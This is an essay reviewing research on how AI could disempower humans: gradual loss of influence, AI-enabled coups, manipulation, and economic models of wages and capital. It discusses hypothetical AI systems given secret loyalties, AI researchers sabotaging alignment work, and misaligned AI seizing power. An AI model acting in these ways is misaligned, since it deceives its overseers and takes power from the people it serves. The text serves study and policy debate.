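Milder versions of the process may already exist. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe private conversations in which a chatbot hardens users' existing views by agreeing with them. They trace this partly to training that rewards user satisfaction. They also worry that people who rely on similarly trained models will express a narrower range of ideas. Both effects can come from models that work as their developers intended, so the usual safety methods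 won't necessarily remove them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* counters that audiences would still choose what to watch and read, and would have the money to pay for it. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit thinks this treats culture too much like a market. Economists usually take preferences as given, but culture largely creates them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what the audience wants. As an example, he says that anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money influence what Elon Musk thinks. Kulveit's critic answers that Musk remains exceptionally productive, and that an idea that left him permanently addicted to his phone would not spread in the same way.

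If Kulveit is right about Musk, money doesn't protect a person's beliefs. But Musk kept his companies, so his case is better evidence that people can lose independent judgment than that they can lose power.

Another participant in the discussion made a stronger case against cultural domination by AI. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to the aristocracy, because no writer who flattered it was nearly as witty. AI could make it easy for every side to produce witty material. If groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of what AI produces, their material might still be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it. This is a good reason to doubt that one side would win by volume alone. It is less reassuring about the guilt-inducing chatbot, which can influence people without winning an argument.

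### The state and the intelligence curse

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares a government that no longer needs people for this to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil. The conference version, *Position* (2025), argues that a state raising most of its money from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

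Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine based a 2025 essay series on the same comparison and called the problem "the intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse government than countries without them. Drago and Laine argue that when powerful people get their income from AI instead of from other people's work, they lose their reason to invest in those people. For example, a ruler who can rent AI engineers may not pay for schools to train human ones.

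In some respects, AI could weaken citizens' influence more than oil does. An oil state still needs human soldiers and doctors, who can refuse to work, whereas AI might eventually replace both. Oil revenue also falls when prices drop, which can force a ruler to bargain with the public for taxes. If most of the world's income came from AI, discontented citizens might have nowhere to move where the government still needed them.

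In other respects the comparison is too pessimistic. Norway was a stable democracy before companies found oil off its coast in 1969, and it later put much of the revenue into a public fund. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, also had elections and courts long before AI. China, its main rival, has no competitive national elections. A government can seize an oil field more easily than it can seize every useful AI system, at least if many firms and households can run their own.

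The comparison is also better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would live in misery. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens free healthcare and well-paid public jobs but very little political say. Rulers of other oil states, such as Equatorial Guinea, have kept much of the money while many people stayed poor. Resource income evidently allows rulers to neglect their people but doesn't force rulers to do so. A state that lived on AI revenue could therefore become an oligarchy whose citizens live comfortably, or something much worse.

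Citizens can also lose their say before AI replaces their labour. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a government agency that invites the public to comment on a proposal. Officials often treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows the subject. Once everyone uses AI to write, that sign becomes useless, even if every letter comes from a real citizen, and officials may misread what the public wants. This problem requires much less automation than the intelligence curse and is much easier to repair, for instance by holding meetings in person.

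### Whether those in charge would lose control too

It is easy to see how ordinary citizens could lose influence to the people who run AI companies and governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the less obvious claim that those people would lose influence too. The critic can't see how this would happen to Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading laboratories if AI did what they asked. The critic argues that there are only a few dozen such people, that they could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading, and that they would have strong reasons to make a deal before it was too late.

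Kulveit replied that this overrates how much such people control even now. A president or chief executive often serves the institution more than it serves him. If a government's AI systems follow the interests of the state, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the systems obey the president personally, the country has moved from a republic towards a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. The critic wonders why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the systems' instructions.

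Duvenaud offered two historical precedents in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter objected that kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully, which would make the history of monarchy look more like an AI takeover than a slow drift. Charles I of England was executed after a conflict with Parliament, James II lost his throne after another, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs, with those examples in mind, gave up power more peacefully.

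The aristocracy is the better precedent, because its share of national wealth could shrink without a violent uprising. But it is a precedent for relative disempowerment, because many aristocratic families stayed rich and they lost ground to other humans, who could bargain with them and marry their children.

### How a loss in one area weakens the others

People who lost influence in only one area could use their influence in others to win it back, but losses in several areas at once would weaken each of these defences. If workers lost their wages, for example, voters could back a tax on AI profits to give everyone an income. But the companies that would pay the tax could spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising against it. Ministers might fear losing the companies' tax revenue or the software their departments ran on. Voters might rely on AI assistants to explain the proposal,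 and some might be fond enough of their AI companions to resent any attempt to restrict them.

This interaction is central to *Position*'s case that people would find the decline hard to stop. It is also an argument against relying on a pension or a vote alone. But the argument depends on companies using their economic power to push for roughly the same policies. A firm that sells to households wants customers with money, so it might support a tax that a firm selling only to governments would oppose.

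The critic argues that a slow decline would give people time to respond. Once it began, they would understand the problem better and could use more capable AI to deal with it, so it may make sense to put off much of the work on gradual decline and concentrate on sudden takeovers, which leave no second chance. Like Jedlička's objection that people would fight back, this is persuasive for the early stages. Time helps less later, because people would be losing the votes, wages and trusted information they need to respond. It therefore matters a great deal how early people notice the decline, and rising living standards could make them notice it later.

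### Whether AI advisers would protect people

Aligned AI, which does what its user or developer wants, might restore people's lost influence. An honest adviser could warn a pensioner that a new law threatened her savings, invest her money and argue for her interests before a regulator. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that many problems of oversight would disappear if everyone had such a representative. It adds that letting aligned AI make decisions could be better than leaving them to people, who are often selfish and incompetent. People could hand over the work of governing and still control the government's aims.

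Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit says his argument holds if an aligned system does roughly what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He concedes that it wouldn't hold if alignment meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. An assistant that serves its user's interests but no one else's falls between these two definitions, and this case matters most in practice.

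Loyal AI assistants might not solve collective problems. Suppose two rival states each have a perfectly faithful AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to an arms race that human negotiators couldn't stop, or they might make threats that are harder to ignore. Competition could also put cautious companies at a disadvantage. A company that lets AI run everything may grow faster than a rival that requires people to approve each decision. The rival could keep up by letting AI run daily operations while people keep the right to decide what to do with the profits. This works only if the AI is aligned well enough to be trusted to hand the profits over.

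Companies might also decline to sell honest advisers. To make the best case for the paper, the critic imagines a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. In this world, customers prefer assistants that flatter them, and developers stop offering assistants that are frank about topics that make the developers look bad. People adopt beliefs that justify their actions, including "successionism", the view that AI should replace humanity. Those who see the problem are a shrinking minority, and everyone else takes their warnings as an attack. The critic found this more convincing than expected, but still doubts that market pressure would work against truth so strongly that nobody could get a warning.

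The critic also doubts that AI would remain loyal enough not to seize power but not loyal enough to help, as this story requires. During the decline, millions of AI researchers, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, could spend years improving alignment. Either they would succeed and the decline would stop, or they would be sabotaging the work and the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. This argument is strong if AI can check whether a system is aligned, but weaker if misalignment shows up only over decades or if nobody pays for the research.

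After a couple of days with the paper, the critic guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The critic's reasoning is stronger than this estimate, because none of the replies explains in detail how a small group with loyal AI would lose control, while it is fairly clear how everyone else would.

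### From disempowerment to extinction

*Position*, by Kulveit and colleagues, concludes that the disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", because it would be global and permanent and people need substantial resources to flourish. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) goes further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He treats the slow transfer of power to AI as the default even if developers solve alignment to individual users, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

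Permanent disempowerment doesn't imply extinction by itself. Pets and royal families have little power over how a country is run, and both tend to live well. Several further things would have to be true:

- No group of people keeps enough control to protect itself, including the owners of AI companies and heads of government.
- People's needs compete with other uses of land, energy and materials, and either prices outrun people's incomes or someone takes their property.
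- Whoever controls the resources doesn't provide a minimum, even if it would cost very little.
- This continues until the last communities die, and nobody reverses it while people can still act.

A simple illustration makes the second of these more precise. Let Y be the size of the economy relative to today's, s the share of income that goes to people, and p the price of necessities relative to today's, after adjusting for general inflation. If people receive all income today, they can then afford sY/p times as much food, housing and energy as they can now.

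| Size of economy (Y) | People's share of income (s) | Price of necessities (p) | Necessities people can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 1 | 5 times today's amount |
| 100 | 5% | 10 | Half of today's amount |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1 | A tenth of today's amount |

In the first row, people have lost 95% of their economic influence but are five times as rich. People could therefore live in great comfort with a shrinking share, unless prices rose too far or their share fell almost to zero. Prices could rise steeply if data centres and solar farms bid for the same land as wheat. A farmer who owned her land could keep growing food whatever the price, unless property taxes rose with the land's value and forced her to sell. These figures are averages, so many people could be destitute even in the first row.

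Property and public provision would therefore do a lot to prevent extinction. The critic suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the yearly return. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new vote each year, though, as Kulveit's reply implies, it would still depend on the state to enforce their ownership. But extinction would follow only if nearly every state stopped enforcing it and private owners, charities and surviving democracies all failed to support people instead, since even a bare minimum in a few countries would keep humanity alive.

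In the critic's best version of the argument, people hand almost all influence to AI systems that return a tiny part of what they produce and put more than 99% of it towards ends that people don't value. If this were permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's and Ord's definitions even if nobody died.

The milder outcome may also be harder to prevent. The critic finds it hard to believe that people would head towards their own deaths without noticing and trying to coordinate, but sees less to stop them from giving up a distant future while they themselves live well. Nearly everyone, including the most powerful, would have a selfish reason to resist extinction, but much less selfish reason to resist a comfortable loss of influence.

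## Arguments that a few people or AI systems could seize control

Some researchers worry that a few people could use AI to seize power deliberately, whereas the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without anyone seeking power. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, clerks and engineers, and they failed if enough of them refused to help. If AI systems could do that work, a very small group might take control of a country, or eventually of the world.

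Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, makes a broad version of this argument in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. She is concerned with an extreme outcome in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Nothing like it exists today, when over two billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that if AI never improved beyond its current level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

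### Why a ruler would need fewer helpers

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Hadshar starts from the leverage people have because others need their work. A government can imprison an engineer, but it needs her cooperation to use her skills. AI that did all economically valuable work more cheaply than people would remove this leverage.

AI would also make it much easier to turn money into labour. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone who wants a workforce of that size has to find people with the right skills and convince them that the project is at least acceptable. Organisations also become harder to run as they grow. With AI, someone with enough computing power could run more copies of a model instead.

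AI labour wouldn't concentrate power if everyone had equal access to it. Hadshar expects access to be very unequal, because rich people can buy more computing power and companies already use some models they don't release. The gap could grow quickly if AI systems learned to do AI research, since each generation would help build the next, a feedback loop researchers call an intelligence explosion. Hadshar accepts that this explosion might stall or that rivals might catch up. In either case, automation could still shift power to a whole class of owners, but rule by a handful of people would be much less likely.

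A hypothetical calculation shows how the need for helpers protects a society. Suppose a plot needs n people, and each of them independently has a probability q of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does so is (1 − q)^n. If q is 1%, this chance is about 90% for a plot of 10 people, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. A plotter who could replace 990 of the 1,000 people with obedient machines would raise the chance from 0.004% to about 90%.

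Real soldiers don't decide independently, which is why very small forces have sometimes carried out successful coups. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Hadshar cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that each soldier in a coup tries to do what the others will do. Plotters can therefore win by making everyone believe they have already won. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, probably in part because soldiers and officials there expect one another to refuse to take part.

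Copies of a single AI model would be even less independent of one another than soldiers are. A million copies with the same training would tend to accept or refuse an order together, so in the calculation they count as closer to one helper than a million. If developers had trained the model to obey the law, a president who ordered it to cancel an election could lose his entire workforce at once. But he might face no refusals at all if he had arranged for the model to obey him personally.

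### Coups with AI systems

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar apply this reasoning to governments in *AI-enabled coups*, which Forethought published in 2025. They describe three general dangers:

- A head of state has military and government AI systems made loyal to him instead of to the law.
- Insiders at an AI company give its systems a secret loyalty, so that the systems appear to serve their buyers but really serve the insiders.
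- A small group has sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's, and uses it to outplan everyone who might stop it.

Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly. Hadshar replied that this makes her more worried, because an army with little practice in checking AI systems might rush to install them when a rival did. She also noted that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years. This is a good answer for a wartime emergency, but in peacetime, slow purchasing would still give legislators and auditors time they could use to write rules.

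Secret loyalties may be easier to detect than the term suggests. Auditors could test a model in many situations, inspect its training data and study its internal workings. Hadshar notes that, when she wrote, the hidden objectives researchers had deliberately trained into models were basic and easy to detect. But a company might deny auditors the access they need. It might also be so far ahead of others that only its own models could understand the model being audited, and those models could share the secret loyalty.

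Competition between AI companies is therefore one of the best protections against a seizure of control. A defence ministry that buys from several suppliers can use one company's models to check another's. This protection mostly disappears if one supplier has a very large lead. An intelligence explosion could create such a lead, which is another reason it is important to the argument.

Employees could also expose a plot. An engineer who found colleagues tampering with a military model could tell a journalist or a regulator. This works only while the company still employs engineers who can understand what they see. Hadshar worries that AI systems will replace the people in companies and government who might have objected, before those systems have a way to report wrongdoing themselves. The order in which jobs are automated could matter as much as the number.

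### From one country to the world

Even a successful coup would give the plotters control of only one country. Hadshar accepts that the path from there to making all the important decisions in the world could be long. Rival states would have strong reasons to resist, and so would most people who are powerful now, because nearly all of them would lose out too.

One route she considers is for a country or company to outgrow everyone else. As a made-up example, suppose a country starts with half of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. The ratio of its output to everyone else's after t years is

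(1.30 / 1.03)^t

which reaches 99 to 1 after about 20 years. If the country starts with a quarter of world output, it takes about 24 years.

Twenty years is a long time to keep a technology from spreading. According to Hadshar, the leading country would probably also have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade and keep its own people from sharing the technology. Its leaders would also have to accept that a faction inside the country might later do the same to them. A faster intelligence explosion would shorten the wait, but these conditions make rule over one country considerably more likely than rule over the world.

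### Elections that stop mattering

Hadshar and Davidson disagree about how central a deliberate seizure would be. Hadshar gives more weight than Davidson to wealth and to people's ability to understand events, though both think all three factors matter. To show how the factors could combine, her article describes an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The United States government fears that China will overtake it, so it puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

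By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, but economic models running on Apex's technology predict that blocking it would wreck the economy. Citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear persuasive reasons to support it. By 2035 the companies' executives could take over the council by force, but they don't need to because it already does what they want.

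Hadshar's scenario depends heavily on officials having no independent source of advice. If a senator could get a second opinion from a capable foreign or open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), the executives would find it much harder to hide what was happening. In the scenario, however, the public has only weaker models, which can't detect the bias.

Voters might not object to a concentration of power even if they could see some of it. In the interview, Hadshar described an America where nobody has a job and elections continue, but biased AI systems help parties choose their candidates. The candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Voters are getting richer and go along with this, so nobody has to persuade them to act against their immediate interests.

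She expects governments to redistribute some of the gains from AI, so the problem in this version is that people who no longer work lose political power because they can't strike.

Qureshi objected that pensioners and unemployed people produce little, yet they can vote now and politicians broadly represent them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes a related point from history. Enslaved people and women began with very little power, and he thinks the moral concerns of elites, backed by public opinion, did more to change their treatment than any gain in bargaining power. Britain, for example, ended the slave trade even though doing so was expensive. Ngo concludes that economic inequality within a fairly democratic rule of law probably wouldn't prevent this kind of progress.

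This is a serious problem for the claim that people without economic leverage will lose their rights. But pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and Britain's abolitionists could print pamphlets and petition Parliament. Moral pressure works only if people know what is happening and rulers have some reason to listen. Ngo himself thinks a small group with a decisive lead in AI might hold power indefinitely.

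Norway's success with oil is also less reassuring than it looks, because oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue, by Hadshar's rough figures, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway's older institutions may have mattered less than its government's continued dependence on citizens for most of its income. That would be bad news for democracies that came to rely almost entirely on AI revenue, though three examples are too few to show which factor mattered more.

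### What manipulation contributes

Manipulation could cause a catastrophe by itself, help someone seize power by other means, or keep a society from responding in time. These outcomes would require very different amounts of persuasive ability. Causing a catastrophe through manipulation alone might require decades of control over what most people believe, but delaying a response might only require creating enough confusion for a few months.

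In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) mostly argues that tools such as news feeds, chatbots and software that coaches a person on how to win someone over could make society worse at responding to problems. He expected the tools to improve gradually while defences improved too, leaving society somewhat worse at reasoning together. Such a society would be slower to notice and solve problems, including problems with AI, and more prone to war and revolution.

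Kokotajlo's more ambitious suggestion was that ideological movements could use the tools to recruit outsiders and keep their own members loyal. Large movements would have more money and data, so the world might end up with fewer, stronger ideologies that rarely split. One reader replied that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, which would still make cooperation difficult. Kokotajlo thought this was a good point. He gave a 5% chance that the whole issue was more important than AI alignment.

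Kokotajlo subtitled the post *AI takeover without AGI or agency?*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can. He later called that wording a mistake. In the comments, however, he described a case where manipulation would cause a takeover. People use a persuasion tool on themselves as a joke, become devoted to making paperclips and keep using the tool so they never change their minds. He called this very unrealistic, but thought many people would use such tools to become more faithful to beliefs they already held, some of them false or harmful.

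In 2021, Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, looked more closely at how persuasive AI would have to be. In her most demanding case, a person knows that an AI avatar may be lying and can fabricate videos. After talking to it, the person still has an even chance of trusting it over other sources for the next few days. In a milder case, someone becomes attached to an AI companion over several months, and it influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.

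Barnes considered the milder case more plausible. She argued on evolutionary grounds that people shouldn't be easy for an untrusted stranger to manipulate in a short conversation. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, partly because they spend so much time with a person, and AI could provide that time cheaply to millions of people. This argument only addresses what is possible, and experiments are needed to measure how persuasive the systems actually are.

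Manipulation plays a different role in each of her worst outcomes. AI tutors and companions could help an authoritarian government pass on its ideology almost unchanged from one generation to the next. Manipulation would then be close to the cause of a permanent bad order, though the government would already need to hold power. Alternatively, the world could divide into ideological groups that can't cooperate. They would then fail to respond to another danger, and that danger would cause the final damage.

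Barnes was unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat, but roughly estimated that it would be a tenth as large as the threat from misaligned AI. She also suggested that about a quarter of the catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve persuasion on a large social scale. On those figures, manipulation matters more as an aid to an AI takeover than as a separate disaster.

A reader responded that Barnes focused too much on impressive chatbots. AI could let one human censor do work that used to take hundreds or thousands, and it could make ordinary propaganda perhaps twice as effective. A government could do both without a system unusually good at conversation. This is a strong point, because a censor can succeed by keeping opponents from finding one another, without changing anyone's mind.

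Ngo distinguishes two ways persuasion by narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks and has no goals of its own, could damage the long-term future. One is what he calls AI propaganda, in which political campaigns or companies damage collective decisions by spreading fairly weak manipulation to very large audiences. He worries most that propaganda could polarise people and stir up strong emotions, which a would-be dictator could use to justify extreme measures. Manipulation would then help someone seize power and also weaken the response.

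Ngo contrasts propaganda with AI mind-hacking, in which an interest group uses a much more powerful system to persuade or coerce a few politicians into doing what it wants. This would directly help the group seize power without having to persuade a whole population. But Ngo expects elites to act quickly against a danger to themselves. He thinks governments would soon ban the most direct forms, and that protective software could become as common as spam filters, though perhaps less effective. Propaganda would be harder to suppress because its targets are less informed and less likely to protect themselves.

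Hadshar similarly treats interference with people's understanding as a contributing factor that probably wouldn't produce extreme concentration of power on its own. Such interference can happen without lies, if companies keep their work secret or events move so fast that only people with the best AI can follow them.

If every side has persuasive AI, a movement for something almost nobody wants will struggle against movements with more appealing ideas. This competition offers less protection if one side has much better systems or can block the others' messages. Even then, that side would need soldiers, money or control of institutions to turn public confusion into power.

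### Human rulers and AI rulers

The seizures of power described so far mostly leave people in charge. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI systems themselves will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, for example by causing its extinction. His argument has four premises: it will be possible to build AI capable of this; incentives and coordination problems mean that someone will build it; aligning such AI is technically hard, so some of it will be misaligned; and misaligned AI will try to disempower people, because doing so helps with a wide range of goals.

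Davidson has pointed out that this closely resembles the argument about coups. In both cases, someone develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, either for itself or for the people who control it. Alignment solves only the first problem, because a model that helps a dictator seize power can be perfectly aligned with him.

The distinction has large consequences for everyone else.

| Outcome for most people | Rule by a small human group | Rule by AI systems |
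|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Unlikely as a goal, since the rulers are human, but a war for control could kill enormous numbers | Possible if the systems don't value people and want the resources that keep them alive |
| Subjection | Likely if the rulers are cruel or fear a revolt | Possible if the systems still need human work or see people as a threat |
| Comfort without a say | Possible if the rulers feel secure and share some of their wealth | Possible if the systems give some weight to human welfare |

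Human rulers are more likely than AI rulers to keep people alive, but they may treat people worse. Hadshar's example of unchecked power is the Khmer Rouge, which killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979. She thinks people willing to seize power are especially likely to have other bad traits. Davidson has argued that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover.

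Human rulers might become gentler if nobody could overthrow them. Dictators often jail critics because they fear losing power, and a secure ruler would have less reason to do so. Hadshar considers this possible but doesn't find it very convincing, because spite and fanaticism would remain. A secure ruler would also face no consequences if he stopped caring about his subjects.

Hadshar observes that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost them very little. A small group based in a rich country could likewise support its own citizens generously and neglect people elsewhere whose work it no longer needed. This would do terrible harm to the neglected people, even if most of humanity survived.

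Rule by one group could reduce some other dangers. A sole AI developer would have no competitor forcing it to cut corners on safety, and no rival great power would remain to fight. Fewer people would have access to AI that could help make biological weapons. But the contest for sole power could first make all of these dangers worse. Hadshar leaves open whether the overall effect on other AI risks would be good or bad.

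A human coup could also end in rule by AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the systems are misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could turn an attempt at dictatorship, which people might survive, into an AI takeover that they might not.

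## Economic models and data on who gains and who loses

Other researchers think takeovers get too much attention. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list harms such as mass job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, concentrated power, a weaker free press and democratic decline. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They argue that if AI resembles earlier technologies, these harms matter far more than catastrophic ones.

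Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's list also appears in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk. They accept the resemblance but point out that her account still relies heavily on hostile actors such as cyberattackers. They are concerned instead about the current path of capitalism, in which companies and officials use AI to pursue interests they already have, worsening existing weaknesses in society.

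### AI as a normal technology

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society, with many points at which governments, firms and individuals can intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI changes society only as fast as people put it to use. They don't mean that its effects are minor, since they compare AI to electricity.

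Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which accompany the essay, divide this chain into four stages. A laboratory invents a method, such as the large language model; a company turns it into a product; individuals start using the product; and eventually organisations, laws and norms adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a model that passes the bar exam isn't yet a useful lawyer, because a lawyer's daily work isn't answering exam questions. According to the slides, about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but they use it in only 0.5–3.5% of their working hours. These figures come from the early years of chatbots and are probably too low now.

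Slow change gives people time to respond, but they may still be unable to reverse it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Gradual disempowerment would be such a transformation, because no earlier technology made human work unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to see that far ahead. They say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers. Their position is therefore a reasonable guide to the next decade or two, but it is little help in judging whether a bad outcome would be permanent.

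An ordinary-looking economy also doesn't show how dangerous AI is in other respects. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up by Kapoor and Narayanan, discusses a writer who agrees that the economic picture so far fits a normal technology but is pessimistic about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks governments should restrict which models companies can release. Narayanan objects that many proposed defences against superintelligence would concentrate corporate and government power. A rule that let only three companies train the most capable models would make dangerous models easier to police but would also create the conditions for the coups that Davidson and Hadshar fear.

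### Who captures the gains from a new machine

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that higher productivity raises wages only if the technology makes an extra worker more valuable to an employer and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. They call the idea that wages rise automatically the "productivity bandwagon." Early in the Industrial Revolution, neither condition held for many British workers, and their wages stagnated for decades.

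Output per worker can rise while the value of an extra worker falls. Suppose a warehouse with 100 workers ships 1,000 parcels a day, or 10 per worker. The owner installs robots and keeps 10 workers, who now ship 100 parcels each. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but an eleventh worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise pay to attract one.

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a formal version of this argument in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. New technology then affects the demand for labour in three main ways:

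- Displacement reduces demand when machines take over tasks that people used to do.
- Higher productivity increases it, because cheaper goods sell in larger quantities and customers have more money to spend elsewhere.
- Reinstatement also increases it, when technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks, and people do 60 of them and receive 60% of income. Automation takes over 12 of their tasks and creates 4 new ones for people. They now do 52 tasks out of 104, and their share of income falls to 50%. To keep it at 60%, the economy would need 30 new human tasks instead of 4.

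Mediocre automation can be worse for workers than excellent automation. If a company replaces its call centre with a chatbot that is only slightly cheaper, the workers lose their jobs but customers save very little, so little new demand arises elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies". They estimate that new tasks for workers roughly offset displacement by automation in the United States in the four decades after the Second World War, but that displacement then sped up and fewer new tasks appeared, well before chatbots arrived.

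Predictions of mass unemployment have a poor record, partly because new tasks are hard to foresee. Narayanan notes that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, yet forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. No identified skill at which radiologists beat AI seems to explain why they kept their jobs, and Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He expects most future work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. Radiology is a single profession, though, with licensing rules and legal liability that many office jobs lack.

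### Wages when machines can do every job

Reinstatement can't help workers if machines also do the new tasks better. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI gradually automates more complex ones. In their model, wages depend mainly on whether AI eventually automates every task.

Wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, because people can move into them. But if human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, because employers have no reason to pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. For example, if a machine that replaces a translator costs $3,000 a year to run, a translator can't ask for much more than that, however rich the economy has become.

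Wages can also fall before machines can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks, where they compete with one another, while new machines and buildings make those workers more productive. Wages fall if automation outpaces investment, but they can rise if investment keeps up, even as machines take over more work. Scarce resources that nobody can manufacture, such as land, could make a fall in wages worse by limiting growth.

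Economists who use the same model can still disagree completely about future wages, because they disagree about whether people will always be better than machines at something. Current wages can't settle the question, since in the model wages can rise for years before full automation.

### A smaller share of a larger income

Total pay is the labour share multiplied by output, so workers can grow richer while their share falls, as in relative disempowerment. The table starts with output of 100 and a labour share of 60%, then reduces the share to 30%.

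| | At the start | Output doubles | Output triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Total pay | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 140 | 210 |

If labour's share of output halves, total pay is unchanged when output doubles and rises by half when output triples. In general, total pay stays the same if output is multiplied by the old labour share divided by the new one. If the share fell from 60% to 10%, output would have to grow sixfold to keep total pay level.

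The speed of these changes also matters. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 37 years to triple. If the labour share fell from 60% to 30% within 10 years while output grew by 2% a year, total pay would fall by about 39%. Many workers would reasonably regard this as a disaster, even if their children later earned more than they ever had.

In the last column, workers' income has risen by 50%, while the income of capital owners has more than quintupled. Workers may therefore be less able than before to buy things that go to the highest bidder, such as a house near a good school, the best lawyer in a lawsuit or control of a newspaper. The income gap doesn't affect the price of bread if farms can grow more wheat.

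Workers also lose bargaining power. Suppose workers and owners each spend 1% of their income on a campaign over a new tax on capital. At the start, workers can spend 0.6 and owners 0.4. After output triples, workers can spend 0.9 and owners 2.1. Owners now outspend workers by more than two to one, even though workers are better off in every material respect. Strikes also do less damage when machines do most of the work. AI companies already spend money on politics. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that concentrated ownership is a more fundamental threat to democracy than misinformation.

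The example treats workers and owners as separate groups, but many people are both. A nurse with a pension fund receives some of the income from capital. How much most people lose therefore depends on who owns the machines.

### Who owns the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who are richest when machines replace labour, or to their heirs. They build on the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

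Their reasoning depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Today, a second hammer is of little use to a carpenter with one pair of hands. As owners add equipment, each piece earns less than the last, and workers become more valuable because they have more to work with, which limits inequality. If machines can work without people, the hundredth robot is about as useful as the first, and owners can keep adding robots without driving down their returns.

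Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which indicates how readily firms use capital in place of labour. In a standard model with fixed technology,

income from capital / income from labour = c × k^((σ − 1)/σ)

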